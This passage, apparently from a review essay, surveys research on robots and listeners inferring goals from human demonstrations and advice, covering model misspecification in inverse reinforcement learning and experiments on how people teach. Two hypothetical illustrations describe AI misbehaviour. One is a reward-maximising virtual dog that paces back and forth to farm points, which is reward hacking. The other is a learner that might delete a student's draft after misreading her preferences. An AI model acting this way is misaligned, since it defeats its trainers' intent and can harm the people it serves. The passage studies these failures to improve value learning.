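The losses for the rug are 0, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.107, so the theorem's ranking holds. But misreading the teacher now adds more than four times as much loss for the literal learner as for the pragmatic one, and the pragmatic learner does better on average once more than about 18% of teachers are pedagogic. The literal learner's mistake is also more harmful, because even after a deliberate demonstration that the rug is off limits, it still rates driving over the rug as probably allowed.

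A short calculation explains the reversal. Suppose that after some signal the correct probability of a hypothesis is p, but the learner believes q. Its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

No learner can avoid the p(1 − p) part of the expected loss, so a learner's regret is (p − q)², the squared gap between the correct belief p and its own belief q. The literal learner's belief is correct with a naive teacher, and the pragmatic learner's is correct with a pedagogic teacher. After any given signal, the regret is therefore the squared gap between the two learners' beliefs, whether the mistake is reading a naive teacher pragmatically or a pedagogic teacher literally. The two mistakes can differ in average regret only because the two teachers give each signal at different rates.

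In the lawn example, the learners disagree only after the teacher takes the pavement, when their beliefs differ by 1/3. Naive teachers take the pavement on three-quarters of their walks and pedagogic teachers on half, so a wrong assumption about the teacher distorts the pragmatic learner's beliefs more often than the literal learner's. In the rug example, the learners disagree most after someone walks round the rug. Pedagogic teachers do that in 10% of households and naive teachers in 1.1%, so there a wrong assumption distorts the literal learner's beliefs more often.

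Literal reading is therefore safer when the learners disagree mainly about ordinary behaviour, such as taking the pavement, and pragmatic reading is safer when they disagree mainly about things people rarely do unless they are teaching. Milli and Dragan are right that their ranking holds in any cooperative game, provided the teacher improves, but this does not imply that literal reading has the lower regret in every such game.

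### How far a wrong model can distort the goal

The discussion so far has assumed that a naive teacher behaves exactly as the literal learner expects. Real people do not fit either learner's model perfectly, and Milli and Dragan found that with human demonstrations a literal robot did no worse than a pragmatic one, even when people were trying to teach. The literal learner usually assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning they take better actions more often. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. They conclude that a designer can make models of this process more accurate but can never realistically remove every error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022)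 therefore examines how much error a designer has to remove.

Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that reading the teacher literally may be worthwhile. A wrong assumption about what kind of irrationality a person had did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she does not look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. A learner that expects her to be noisily rational infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

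Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the learner's model of a person can lead to large errors in the inferred reward when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a joystick. For any model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data. Yet the learner infers a reward whose squared distance from the true one is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the learner observes. A narrow spike of probability at one angle can therefore mislead the learner while barely affecting the person's behaviour as a whole.

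Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived, and they prove a more hopeful result for better-behaved cases. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which gives it a single peak. Roughly, as a parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. If this holds for both the person and the model, then

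expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · D

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c measures how sharply the curve bends. Halving the divergence halves the bound. Hong and colleagues admit that the condition fails in some simple navigation problems. A designer who relied on the bound in those problems could get catastrophic results without noticing, they write.

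Experiments by Hong and colleagues support the hopeful result. In one, they trained a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to imitate 10 people playing a lunar-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers then moved the learner's model of the player in steps from near-perfect play towards this human policy, and the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This was an easy test, because the learner had only one number to infer and the model moved directly towards the truth.

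Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions, because two rewards can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if two rewards rank all policies alike. A learner that is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts future rewards, or about how actions change the world, cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 on this measure, and at 0.5 two rewards are almost unrelated.

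The discounting result follows from a known ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour. One can assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the weight the person puts on the next step compared with the present one. Over a long run the added terms cancel, apart from a constant, so they do not change the person's behaviour and the learner cannot tell whether they are there. But if the learner assumes γ = 0.99 when the true value is 0.98, the terms no longer cancel, and each arrival in a state is worth an extra 0.01 × Φ. If Φ is 1,000 for one state, the learner may credit the person with 10 spurious points for every visit. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in γ can create enough spurious reward to outweigh the real reward.

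Hong and colleagues, by contrast, derive a bound on the divergence D that shrinks in proportion to the error in γ. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which removes the ambiguity, while Skalse and Abate keep the ambiguity and seek a worst-case guarantee. They grant that a designer could avoid some of the bad cases by limiting which rewards the learner considers, as the lawn example does by allowing only two, but the true reward must then be among those allowed.

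Some errors are harmless by Skalse and Abate's measure. If the learner is wrong only about how noisy a noisily rational person is, it infers the right reward on the wrong scale, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a wrong noise level as harmless. It concludes that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about the objective, the learned reward carries over to new settings about as well as their own behaviour does. Its framework does not cover perfectly rational demonstrators.

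Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people better can make inference worse. In their example, goal A occurs three times in the data, with the signals x, x and y. Goal B occurs six times, with y twice and z four times. An accurate model of the teacher matches these frequencies, while an inaccurate one has the teacher giving y two-thirds of the time under B, when the true share is one-third. The learner starts from even odds and is uncertain only after y. With the accurate model, it then gives each goal a probability of 1/2, so its probability of getting all three y cases right is 1/8. With the inaccurate model, it gives B a probability of 2/3, and its probability of getting all three right rises to 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27.

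The inaccurate model does better because the learner's prior is also wrong. The learner gives A and B even odds, but B is twice as common in the data, and the model's error happens to offset this. With the correct prior, the accurate model would do better. Still, designers can seldom correct every part of a learner at once, and correcting one part may leave an error in another with nothing to offset it.

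A learner also cannot in general work out a person's goals and habits together from the same behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof of this by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Someone who always takes the pavement may dislike grass and choose well, or like grass and choose badly. To tell which, the learner needs an assumption about her or other data on how people behave.

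These results count against literal learners as well as pragmatic ones, because most of them concern noisily rational models like L0's. They still give the literal side some support. L1 builds on L0's model of ordinary behaviour, so it can inherit that model's errors, and it adds an assumption about teaching. But the rug example shows that an extra assumption need not increase expected loss.

Pragmatic reasoning can also be fairly robust when the mismatch is small. Wang and colleagues simulated teachers and learners whose tables of signals and hypotheses differed in 3% of their entries. Pairs that reasoned until their numbers stopped changing coped better than pairs that stopped after one round, but pairs coped worse the more strictly they favoured the best signal. Strictness also matters in the lawn example. With a naive teacher, a learner that expects her always to cross open grass has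 a regret of 1/12, while one that expects her to cross three times in four has a regret of 1/75. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, however, both sides reasoned to the same depth and differed only in their tables, whereas Milli and Dragan worry about teachers who do not reason about the learner at all.

### Making learners easier to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest that designers stop trying to make robots more pragmatic and instead help people become better teachers. "Perhaps simpler robots are actually better," they write, if people find them easier to teach. Their ranking supports this suggestion more directly than it supports literal reading in general. With a literal learner, a teacher who improves can only raise the payoff. In the lawn example, a better teacher cuts the loss from 1/6 to 1/18, while making the learner pragmatic without changing the teacher raises it to 1/4. Malik and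 colleagues' simulated cooking games, where the person's teaching mattered most, also support the suggestion. Milli and Dragan do not design or test a simpler robot that is easier to teach.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring people's choices closer to the rule a learning algorithm assumed they were following, without changing what they wanted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two clips of behaviour and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. The algorithm may assume that they prefer the clip that earns more points, or the one with the better decisions. These can differ, because a vehicle that collects coins on the way may end a clip with more points than one that heads straight for a distant goal worth far more.

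They did this in three ways. Showing people the points or the quality of the decisions brought their choices close to either rule, but a designer must already know the reward function to calculate these figures. Training people to follow a rule also worked well. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some rules and settings but not others.

The training did not reliably carry over to new tasks. In a follow-up experiment, people who had learned one of the rules made choices that no longer conformed to it at all when the task changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that applying the rule was too tiring, so a learner that is simple to build may still require a lot of effort from its teacher.

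## The case for inferring what kind of teacher it is

Training people to teach requires them to adapt to the learner. The learner can do some of the adapting instead by keeping several models of its teacher and using her behaviour to decide how much weight to give each one. Its designer then does not have to decide in advance whether people teach or simply do the task.

### Both teachers on one lawn

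Suppose the robot beside the lawn thinks its teacher is equally likely to be naive or pedagogic. A naive teacher takes the pavement past half of the open lawns, and a pedagogic teacher never takes it past an open lawn. The robot therefore expects a pavement walk with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4 if the lawn is open, and with probability 1 if it is forbidden. After seeing a pavement walk, it believes the lawn is forbidden with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.8, compared with 2/3 for the literal learner and 1 for the pragmatic learner.

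With a pedagogic teacher, this mixed learner errs only on the half of the lawns that are off limits. Its squared error there is 0.2² = 0.04, so its average loss is 0.02. With a naive teacher, it also has a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64 on the quarter of walks where the lawn is open but she takes the pavement, so its average loss is 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18.

| Learner | Loss with a naive teacher | Loss with a pedagogic teacher | Average if half the teachers are of each kind |
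|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| Pragmatic | 0.250 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Mixed | 0.180 | 0.020 | 0.100 |

If the designer knows the teacher's type, the mixed learner is never the best choice, but it is always close. Its maximum regret is 0.02, compared with 0.056 for the literal learner and 0.083 for the pragmatic one. The mixed learner assumes even odds that a teacher is pedagogic, but this doesn't have to be accurate, since it does better than both of the others whenever between 27% and 78% of teachers are pedagogic.

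On a single walk, this learner behaves exactly like one that expects a single type of teacher who crosses open grass three times in four. Keeping the two types separate helps when the robot meets the same person again. Each time she crosses a lawn, the odds that she is pedagogic double. After three crossings they are 8 to 1, so if she takes the pavement past a fourth lawn, the robot assigns a probability of 18/19, or about 0.95, to that lawn being off limits. If the robot instead discovers that a lawn she walked past was open, she cannot be the pedagogic teacher, and from then on it interprets her choices as the literal learner would.

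### How many choices the speaker has in mind

Sumers and colleagues apply the same idea to language. Their mushroom guide always wants to help, but the listener does not know how many of its future choices the guide is trying to help with.

The task is a contextual bandit, a series of choices that each earn a reward and have no effect on the next. There are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its two features. Green adds 2 and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and red and solid add 0. Each patch holds three different kinds, and the guide can see only the first patch. She may give an instruction, which names one mushroom to take, or a description, which states the value of one feature.

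Her utility for an utterance combines its effects on the visible patch and on later ones:

U = (1/H) · Present + (1 − 1/H) · Future

Present is the reward a literal listener would expect to earn in the visible patch after hearing her, and Future is its expected reward averaged over all 84 possible patches. H is her horizon. At H = 1 only the visible patch counts, and it matters less as H grows.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth −1 and a solid blue one worth −2. The formulas then give these rewards per patch for three things the guide might say:

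| Utterance | First patch | Average later patch | U at H = 1 | U at H = 3 | U at H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.63 | 1.08 |

The instruction is best when the guide stays with the newcomer for every choice. It helps little in later patches because only a third of them contain a spotted red mushroom, and a literal listener picks at random in the rest. "Green is +2" is useless in the first patch, which has nothing green, but it helps in about three-quarters of later patches. Sumers and colleagues found the same progression in their simulations, from the spotted red mushroom to the blue feature to the green one. They also found that instructions do comparatively better when patches hold more mushrooms, because a single feature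 then often doesn't identify the best one.

As in the simulated kitchens, the speaker chooses with probability proportional to exp(β · U), and the pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to her choice. Write w for the feature values, s for the visible patch and u for the utterance. A listener that does not know the horizon adds up the possibilities:

L1(w | s, u) ∝ P(w) · Σ_H S1(u | w, s, H) · P(H)

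The learner starts by treating horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 as equally likely. An instruction shifts its belief towards the short horizons, and a description shifts it towards the long ones.

Even at H = 1, the guide chooses her words for their effect on the listener, so none of these speakers is a naive teacher like the walker who takes whichever route suits her. The model therefore assumes that the speaker is trying to help and infers how far her advice is meant to reach.

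### Advice for tourists

To test the model, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed their comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 utterances. The guides saw each tourist's first patch and knew how many more the tourist would visit (0, 1 or 3), but could not see those patches. They chose each utterance from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never learned how the tourists fared.

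The guides mostly gave instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. The researchers then gave the utterances to different simulated listeners and measured the average reward each listener would earn across all possible patches. Picking at random would earn 0, and always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75.

In a second test, each listener started from the advice and kept learning from its own picks. At each patch, it drew one set of feature values at random from its current beliefs, took the mushroom that looked best under those values, and updated its beliefs from the reward. Regret in this test is the total reward lost over 25 picks compared with always taking the best mushroom.

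| Listener | Average future reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Inferring the horizon gave a reward only 0.01 higher than knowing it. The difference was statistically significant, and it suggests that people did not plan for exactly the horizon the experimenters had set. In the second test, the listener that knew the horizon did better, which Sumers and colleagues attribute to the inferring listener's extra uncertainty.

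Most of the improvement in these figures comes from having advice at all and then from reading it pragmatically. Inferring the horizon raises the reward by only 0.03 over assuming a horizon of 4. It is mainly useful as protection against a wrong guess, since a designer who assumed 1 instead of 4 would have got a reward of 0.83. The researchers also set β to 3 because that worked best on these same utterances, which slightly inflates the pragmatic listeners' scores. But the listener that infers the horizon scored at least 0.85 at every whole-number value of β from 1 to 10, so its lead over the literal listener does not depend on that choice.

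The gains came entirely from instructions. The listener that infers the horizon earned 0.42 more than the literal listener on the 1,203 instructions, but 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions. The literal listener here is the kind that follows orders, which is one reason the result differs from Milli and Dragan's.

The loss on descriptions comes from a wrong assumption about the speaker. By the model's formulas, the true statement "spotted is +1" gives a literal listener an average reward of 0.56 on later patches, while the false statement "spotted is +2" gives it 0.64, because the listener chooses imperfectly and follows a larger number more reliably. A speaker who cared only about the listener's reward would exaggerate. The pragmatic listener allows for this, so when it hears "+1" it still assigns a fairly high probability to +2. But the real guides almost always chose true descriptions,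 even when an exaggeration would have led to a higher reward.

A listener that reasoned about instructions and took descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.98 on the same utterances, more than any listener in the experiment. Sumers and colleagues suggest a similar fix, which is to model speakers who care about truth as well as reward. They also acknowledge that their setting is simple. Each guide says one thing, the listener knows what every word means, and no choice affects a later one.

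### Listeners who make allowances for a child

Human listeners also adjust to the speaker. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025), participants saw three coloured shapes and a message such as "red", then divided 100 points among the shapes according to which one they thought the sender meant. In a typical case, the red shapes were a square and a triangle. The sender could send "triangle" but not "square", so a sender who meant the triangle could have made that clear.

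The arithmetic is the same as in the lawn example. Someone who means the square has to send "red". Someone who means the triangle sends "red" half the time if she picks any true message at random, and never if she always picks the clearest one. If a listener thinks the sender always picks the clearest message with probability λ, it should give the square a probability of 2 ÷ (3 − λ). This is 2/3 when λ is 0, 0.8 when λ is 1/2, and 1 when λ is 1.

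Half the participants in each experiment believed that another adult had sent the messages, and half believed that a four-year-old had. In the first experiment, with 79 people, participants gave the square or its equivalent an average of 70.8 points when they thought the sender was an adult and 57.3 when they thought it was a child. In the story for the child condition, the children were writing to an alien, which may have lowered expectations by itself. A second experiment with 160 people replaced the alien with photographs of a real four-year-old, and the averages were 70.7 and 62.2. Mayn and colleagues also report finding no clear effect in a version with neither the alien nor the photographs. They suspect that just mentioning a child does not lead people to imagine how a child would do the task.

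The two averages for the child are below 66.7, the lowest value that the formula allows. Many participants split their points evenly between the two red shapes, and in the second experiment more than 40% in each condition explained their answer as a guess. An even split is too low even for a sender who picks true messages at random, so these listeners missed an inference that the literal learner on the lawn would have made. Participants who reasoned about the alternatives were also less sure when the sender was a child (76 points against 85). The experiments measured how much people adjust, but not whether the adjustment makes them more accurate, which depends on what real four-year-olds would send.

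These participants knew who the speaker was supposed to be, but a machine may have to infer this from the speaker's behavior. People can do this too. Mayn and colleagues describe earlier studies of adjectives such as "tall", which usually lead listeners to expect a contrast with something shorter nearby. Listeners who heard a speaker use such adjectives without a contrast stopped expecting one, but only after they had heard her do it enough.

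### What behaviour cannot settle

The robot on the lawn also needs many observations to infer the walker's type. One pavement walk raises its belief that she is naive from 50% to only 60%. If it watches her pass many different lawns and never finds out which of the lawns where she kept to the pavement were open, it typically needs more than 20 walks to reach odds of 20 to 1 about her type. A robot that takes one demonstration from a stranger therefore relies almost entirely on its prior beliefs about teachers. Words can be more revealing, since the choice between an instruction and a description is itself evidence about the speaker's horizon.

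More evidence does not fully correct the learner if the real type of teacher is missing from its list. Suppose the walker always takes the pavement because she dislikes wet shoes. Her walks give no evidence about the lawn, so the right belief in "off limits" stays at 1/2. As the pavement walks add up, the mixed learner becomes almost certain, wrongly, that she is naive, and its belief in "off limits" falls from 0.8 and settles at 2/3. That is closer to 1/2 than the pragmatic learner's belief of 1.

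More complicated habits can have stranger consequences. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that can explain her behaviour only by an excessive love of short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing all night. It might then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

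Milli and Dragan tried to improve their pragmatic robot by having it expect a blend of naive and pedagogic behaviour. The blend predicted real teachers' demonstrations far better than the naive or pedagogic model alone, but it did not make the robot's inferences more accurate.

A longer list of teachers creates a different problem. Suppose the list includes a contrary teacher, who crosses the grass only when it is off limits, and the robot considers her as likely as the pedagogic one and rules out everyone else. After seeing the teacher walk on the pavement, the robot believes "off limits" with probability 1/2, as it did before the walk. Watching for longer does not help it tell which teacher it has, because both cross half of all lawns.

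The contrary teacher is an example of a limit that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which is that behaviour alone does not reveal both a person's goals and her habits. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. Another is that she wants exactly the actions she takes, each for its own sake. For every sensible explanation, there is also one of about the same complexity in which she wants the opposite and is bad at getting it. The argument about simplicity is only semi-formal, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the programming language used to write it down.

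Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about the person's goals or how she plans, and that no amount of observation can supply them. A short list of teacher types is one such assumption. The mixed learner on the lawn makes progress because its designer left the contrary teacher off the list.

Shah and colleagues tested how few assumptions a designer needs to make. They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, without listing possible biases, and then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. They assumed throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also needed a way to rule out contrary explanations, and they tried two. The first was to give the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. The second was to give it none,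 but to start the network as an imitation of a perfect planner, on the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Either would work in the lawn example, where one walk past grass that the robot knows to be open distinguishes a contrary teacher from a pedagogic one.

The demonstrators were simulated agents that moved around a grid with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the chance of slipping. Each kind had a version that also chose actions with some randomness. The score is the reward earned by acting on the learner's conclusions, as a share of the maximum.

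| What the network learned from | Average score over 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Simulated perfect planners only | 67% |
| Simulated noisily rational planners only | 80% |
| The demonstrator, with most rewards known | 90% |
| The demonstrator, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| The demonstrator, with neither anchor | 3% |

Learning a person's biases therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with an anchor. Without an anchor, the network predicted the demonstrators' actions well but learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

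The flexible network also lost some reward because it plans only approximately. With a perfect demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum reward, while the network that knew most of the rewards earned 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases, but their full results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact planner did better than the network with all six noiseless demonstrators, including the biased ones. With the six noisy demonstrators, it did worse in five cases, sometimes earning less than 10%, and it averaged 72% over all 12.

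All of this was in simulation. Shah and colleagues also call it a very strong assumption that a person has the same biases across many tasks. The mixed learner on the lawn depends on a similar assumption. What it learned about the walker from three lawns helps it on the fourth only if she is still teaching there.

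## How people in fact teach

The best assumption for the robot on the lawn depends on how many walkers are teaching. Psychologists study this by giving two groups of people the same task and telling only one group that somebody will learn from watching them. If people teach as a pragmatic learner expects, the group that was told should do the task less efficiently, in ways that help a learner tell one goal from another.

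### Doing a task and showing it

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports one such experiment, in which 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid some of them for reaching the goal. They told the others that a partner who didn't know where the goal was would see their moves, and promised them a bonus based on how well the partner then did. Any route that ends at the goal reveals it, but some routes reveal it sooner. If one goal is up and to the right and another is in the lower right corner, someone who goes right first could be heading for either, while someone who goes up first is probably heading for the upper one.

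For two of the goals, the researchers could class one way of reaching the goal as more informative. People with a partner chose it in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people without one. For the remaining goal, the model predicted no difference, but people with a partner changed direction more than once in 0.83 out of 3 trials, compared with 0.26 for people without one. Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to look as if they were heading straight for the goal.

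In another experiment, teachers had more to convey. Each of 58 people steered a circle across a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions. Everyone first practised with all eight, then played again knowing which colours were safe. For 29 people, only their own points counted. The other 29 also expected a partner to watch their moves without seeing the points, then play on a new grid and add to their bonus.

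The partner plays on a new grid, where the colours carry over but the route does not, so a teacher has a reason to visit colours that she could have avoided. If the partner played on the same grid, the best lesson would be an efficient route to copy.

| Average behaviour | Only doing the task | Showing it to a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
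| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |

Entropy is 0 when all the visits are to one colour and rises as they spread more evenly across colours. The tiles people visited changed only modestly, and the clearest change was in looping. People with a partner went back and forth across the border between two safe colours, which nobody would do just to reach the goal. Extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose them any points, and the two groups won about the same number of points.

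### Planning around an observer's beliefs

The model in *Showing versus Doing* is the pedagogic teacher T1, with whole routes as the demonstrations. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) turned this model into a planning problem. An ordinary planner works out how each step will change its position. Their demonstrator also works out how each step will change the beliefs of a literal observer, who assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task. She then picks the steps that best combine earning points herself with leading the observer to believe the truth.

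This explains the loops. Suppose people step on a nearby orange tile half the time if it is safe, and one time in ten, by mistake, if it is dangerous. After seeing one step, an observer who started with even odds puts the probability that the tile is safe at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6. If the demonstrator returns and steps on it again, the probability rises to 25/26, because two mistakes in a row are unlikely. A demonstrator who cares only about reaching the goal gains nothing from the second visit.

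This demonstrator becomes an ordinary planner if she gives no weight to the observer's beliefs. Ho and colleagues could therefore test how much adding a concern for beliefs improved the model's fit to each person's moves on the coloured tiles. The fuller model has three extra parameters, so the test statistic should average about 3 by chance alone. It averaged 3.5 for people who were only doing the task and 13.5 for people who were showing it. Random movement cannot account for the difference, because the ordinary planner model also allows random moves.

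However, scores varied widely among people with a partner. The standard deviation was 8.8, so someone one standard deviation below the average would score 4.7. A test on that person's moves alone would need a score of 7.8 to distinguish them from an ordinary planner at the usual 5% level. Ho and colleagues also simulated an observer that started out unsure whether each person was teaching. It gave "teaching" a higher probability for those who were, but only by an estimated 0.09. Like the robot on the lawn, it learned little about the type of teacher from a short demonstration.

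In a further experiment with 80 people, teaching could lose players points. They lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile. The jumpers on a grid were either all strong, working three times in four, or all weak, working one time in four. Forty-one players knew that a partner would watch them and then say which kind the jumpers were. These players gained 50 points if the partner was right and lost 50 if the partner was wrong. The other 39 just played the game.

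Players with a partner made about 0.7 more jumps per round than players without one, and the odds that a jump was risky (that it might land on red) were about 2.7 times as high. A player who tries to jump over a red tile loses an average of 2.5 points in penalties if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak, so a sensible player tries it mainly when they are strong. An observer who understands this can treat the attempt as evidence of strength even when it fails, but one who only counts how often jumps succeed learns no more from a risky jump than from a safe one.

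In Ho and colleagues' simulations, a demonstrator planning for the observer who only counts successes jumped more often but took no extra risks. Real players took extra risks, which suggests they expected an observer who infers goals and expectations from behaviour, as the literal learner L0 does. They also had a strong incentive to teach, since their partner's answer mattered as much as reaching the goal.

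### Choosing examples

People who teach by example have less to plan because they do not have to complete a task at the same time. Shafto and colleagues asked students to choose examples of three kinds of concept. In the rectangle game, 18 students marked two points for each of 30 rectangles. When they marked points inside, they strongly preferred corners, by 0.87 to 0.13 after adjusting for area. When they marked points outside, nearly all the points were close to the edge. The model predicts both habits. It also predicts that students will choose *opposite* corners, but the count of corner points does not show whether they did.

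In the next experiment, 28 students saw 27 cards, each showing a line, and most of the lines were close to average length. The students had to choose three cards that would teach someone how line lengths varied. The model favours one short, one medium and one long line, which together show the middle and the range. Just under half the students chose such a set, but the model still predicted the choices far better than random sampling did.

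The last concept was a pattern of causes. Thirty students learned how three made-up events, such as "ziffing", set each other off. They then chose two events to switch on for a learner who could not see the connections. If A and B each cause C, the best lesson is to switch on A and then B, because each will probably set off C but not the other. Across three causal patterns, the students' choices closely matched the model's predictions (correlations of 0.94 to 0.97), though each correlation is based on only six possible pairs of choices.

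Even young children choose examples with a learner in mind. Shafto and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which six-year-olds taught facts about animals. To teach a fact about dogs, the children tended to prefer a varied set, such as a golden retriever, a dalmatian and a collie, over three dalmatians. In a 1997 study, adults teaching categories with hard-to-see boundaries chose examples well away from the boundary. By contrast, the rectangle players marked outside points near the edge. The model reproduces both patterns once it allows for learners who may misjudge a borderline example, so the most useful example depends on what the learner can perceive.

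Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, studied a harder problem, where people had to teach the parts of something by showing the whole. Their 151 teachers played artisans visiting 18 villages. Each village liked three short bead patterns, and the teacher had to make one necklace of ten orange and green beads that contained all three. Teachers could earn a bonus if later participants learned well from their necklaces.

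Suppose a village likes the patterns 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours. Both 0000000111 and 0001100011 contain all three patterns, but 0000000111 also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns, while 0001100011 fits 46. A learner that only rules out sets that do not fit would therefore give the right set a probability of 1/14 after seeing 0000000111 and 1/47 after seeing 0001100011.

The less ambiguous necklace is also simpler. Ham and colleagues measured complexity by estimating the length of the shortest computer program that would produce each necklace. Their sample necklaces scored from about 24 to 29. People's necklaces scored 0.57 lower on average than random necklaces with the required patterns. Necklaces from a pedagogic model scored 0.24 lower, although the model had no built-in preference for simplicity. Choosing for the learner's benefit therefore accounts for less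 than half of people's preference for simplicity.

Much of the rest seems to come from how people expect a learner to read. To teach 00, 100 and 101, people tended to choose 0010010100, in which the three patterns follow one another from the first bead. The model favoured 1000000101, which lacks this arrangement. A pedagogic model with an added preference for left-to-right order fitted people's choices better than the original model or the preference alone. A model that preferred simplicity without considering the learner fitted worse than the original. Later participants also recovered more patterns from people's necklaces than from the model's, so people probably taught better by departing from the model.

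### Rewards and punishments as messages

People also teach by reacting to what a learner does. A reinforcement learner tries to collect as much reward as possible, so letting a human teacher give the rewards may seem a natural way to train it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, compared two accounts of what teachers expect from the learner: that it will maximise its total reward, or that it will treat each reward or punishment as a comment on its last action.

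In the two experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, people trained a virtual animal, giving feedback on isolated actions in one and throughout the animal's learning in the other. Both experiments supported the account that feedback is a comment. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) contrast the same two accounts in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, and also favor communication over reinforcement.

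An invented example shows why this is a problem for a learner that maximises reward. A virtual dog has to walk three steps along a path to a door, where the lesson ends. The trainer gives it 1 point for each step forward and takes away half a point for each step back. The points are clear as comments on each step, because forward is right and back is wrong. But going straight to the door earns only 3 points. The dog gains another half point each time it steps back and then forward again, so it earns the most by pacing back and forth for as long as it can.

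The trainer could prevent this by taking away at least as many points for a step back as they give for a step forward. But someone commenting on each step has no reason to add up the comments over a loop. The dog fails because it tries to collect as many points as it can, when the trainer meant them as information about which steps to take.

People also seem to expect punishment to work as communication. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment to be as effective as a harmful one if it communicates something.

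### Teachers who simply perform

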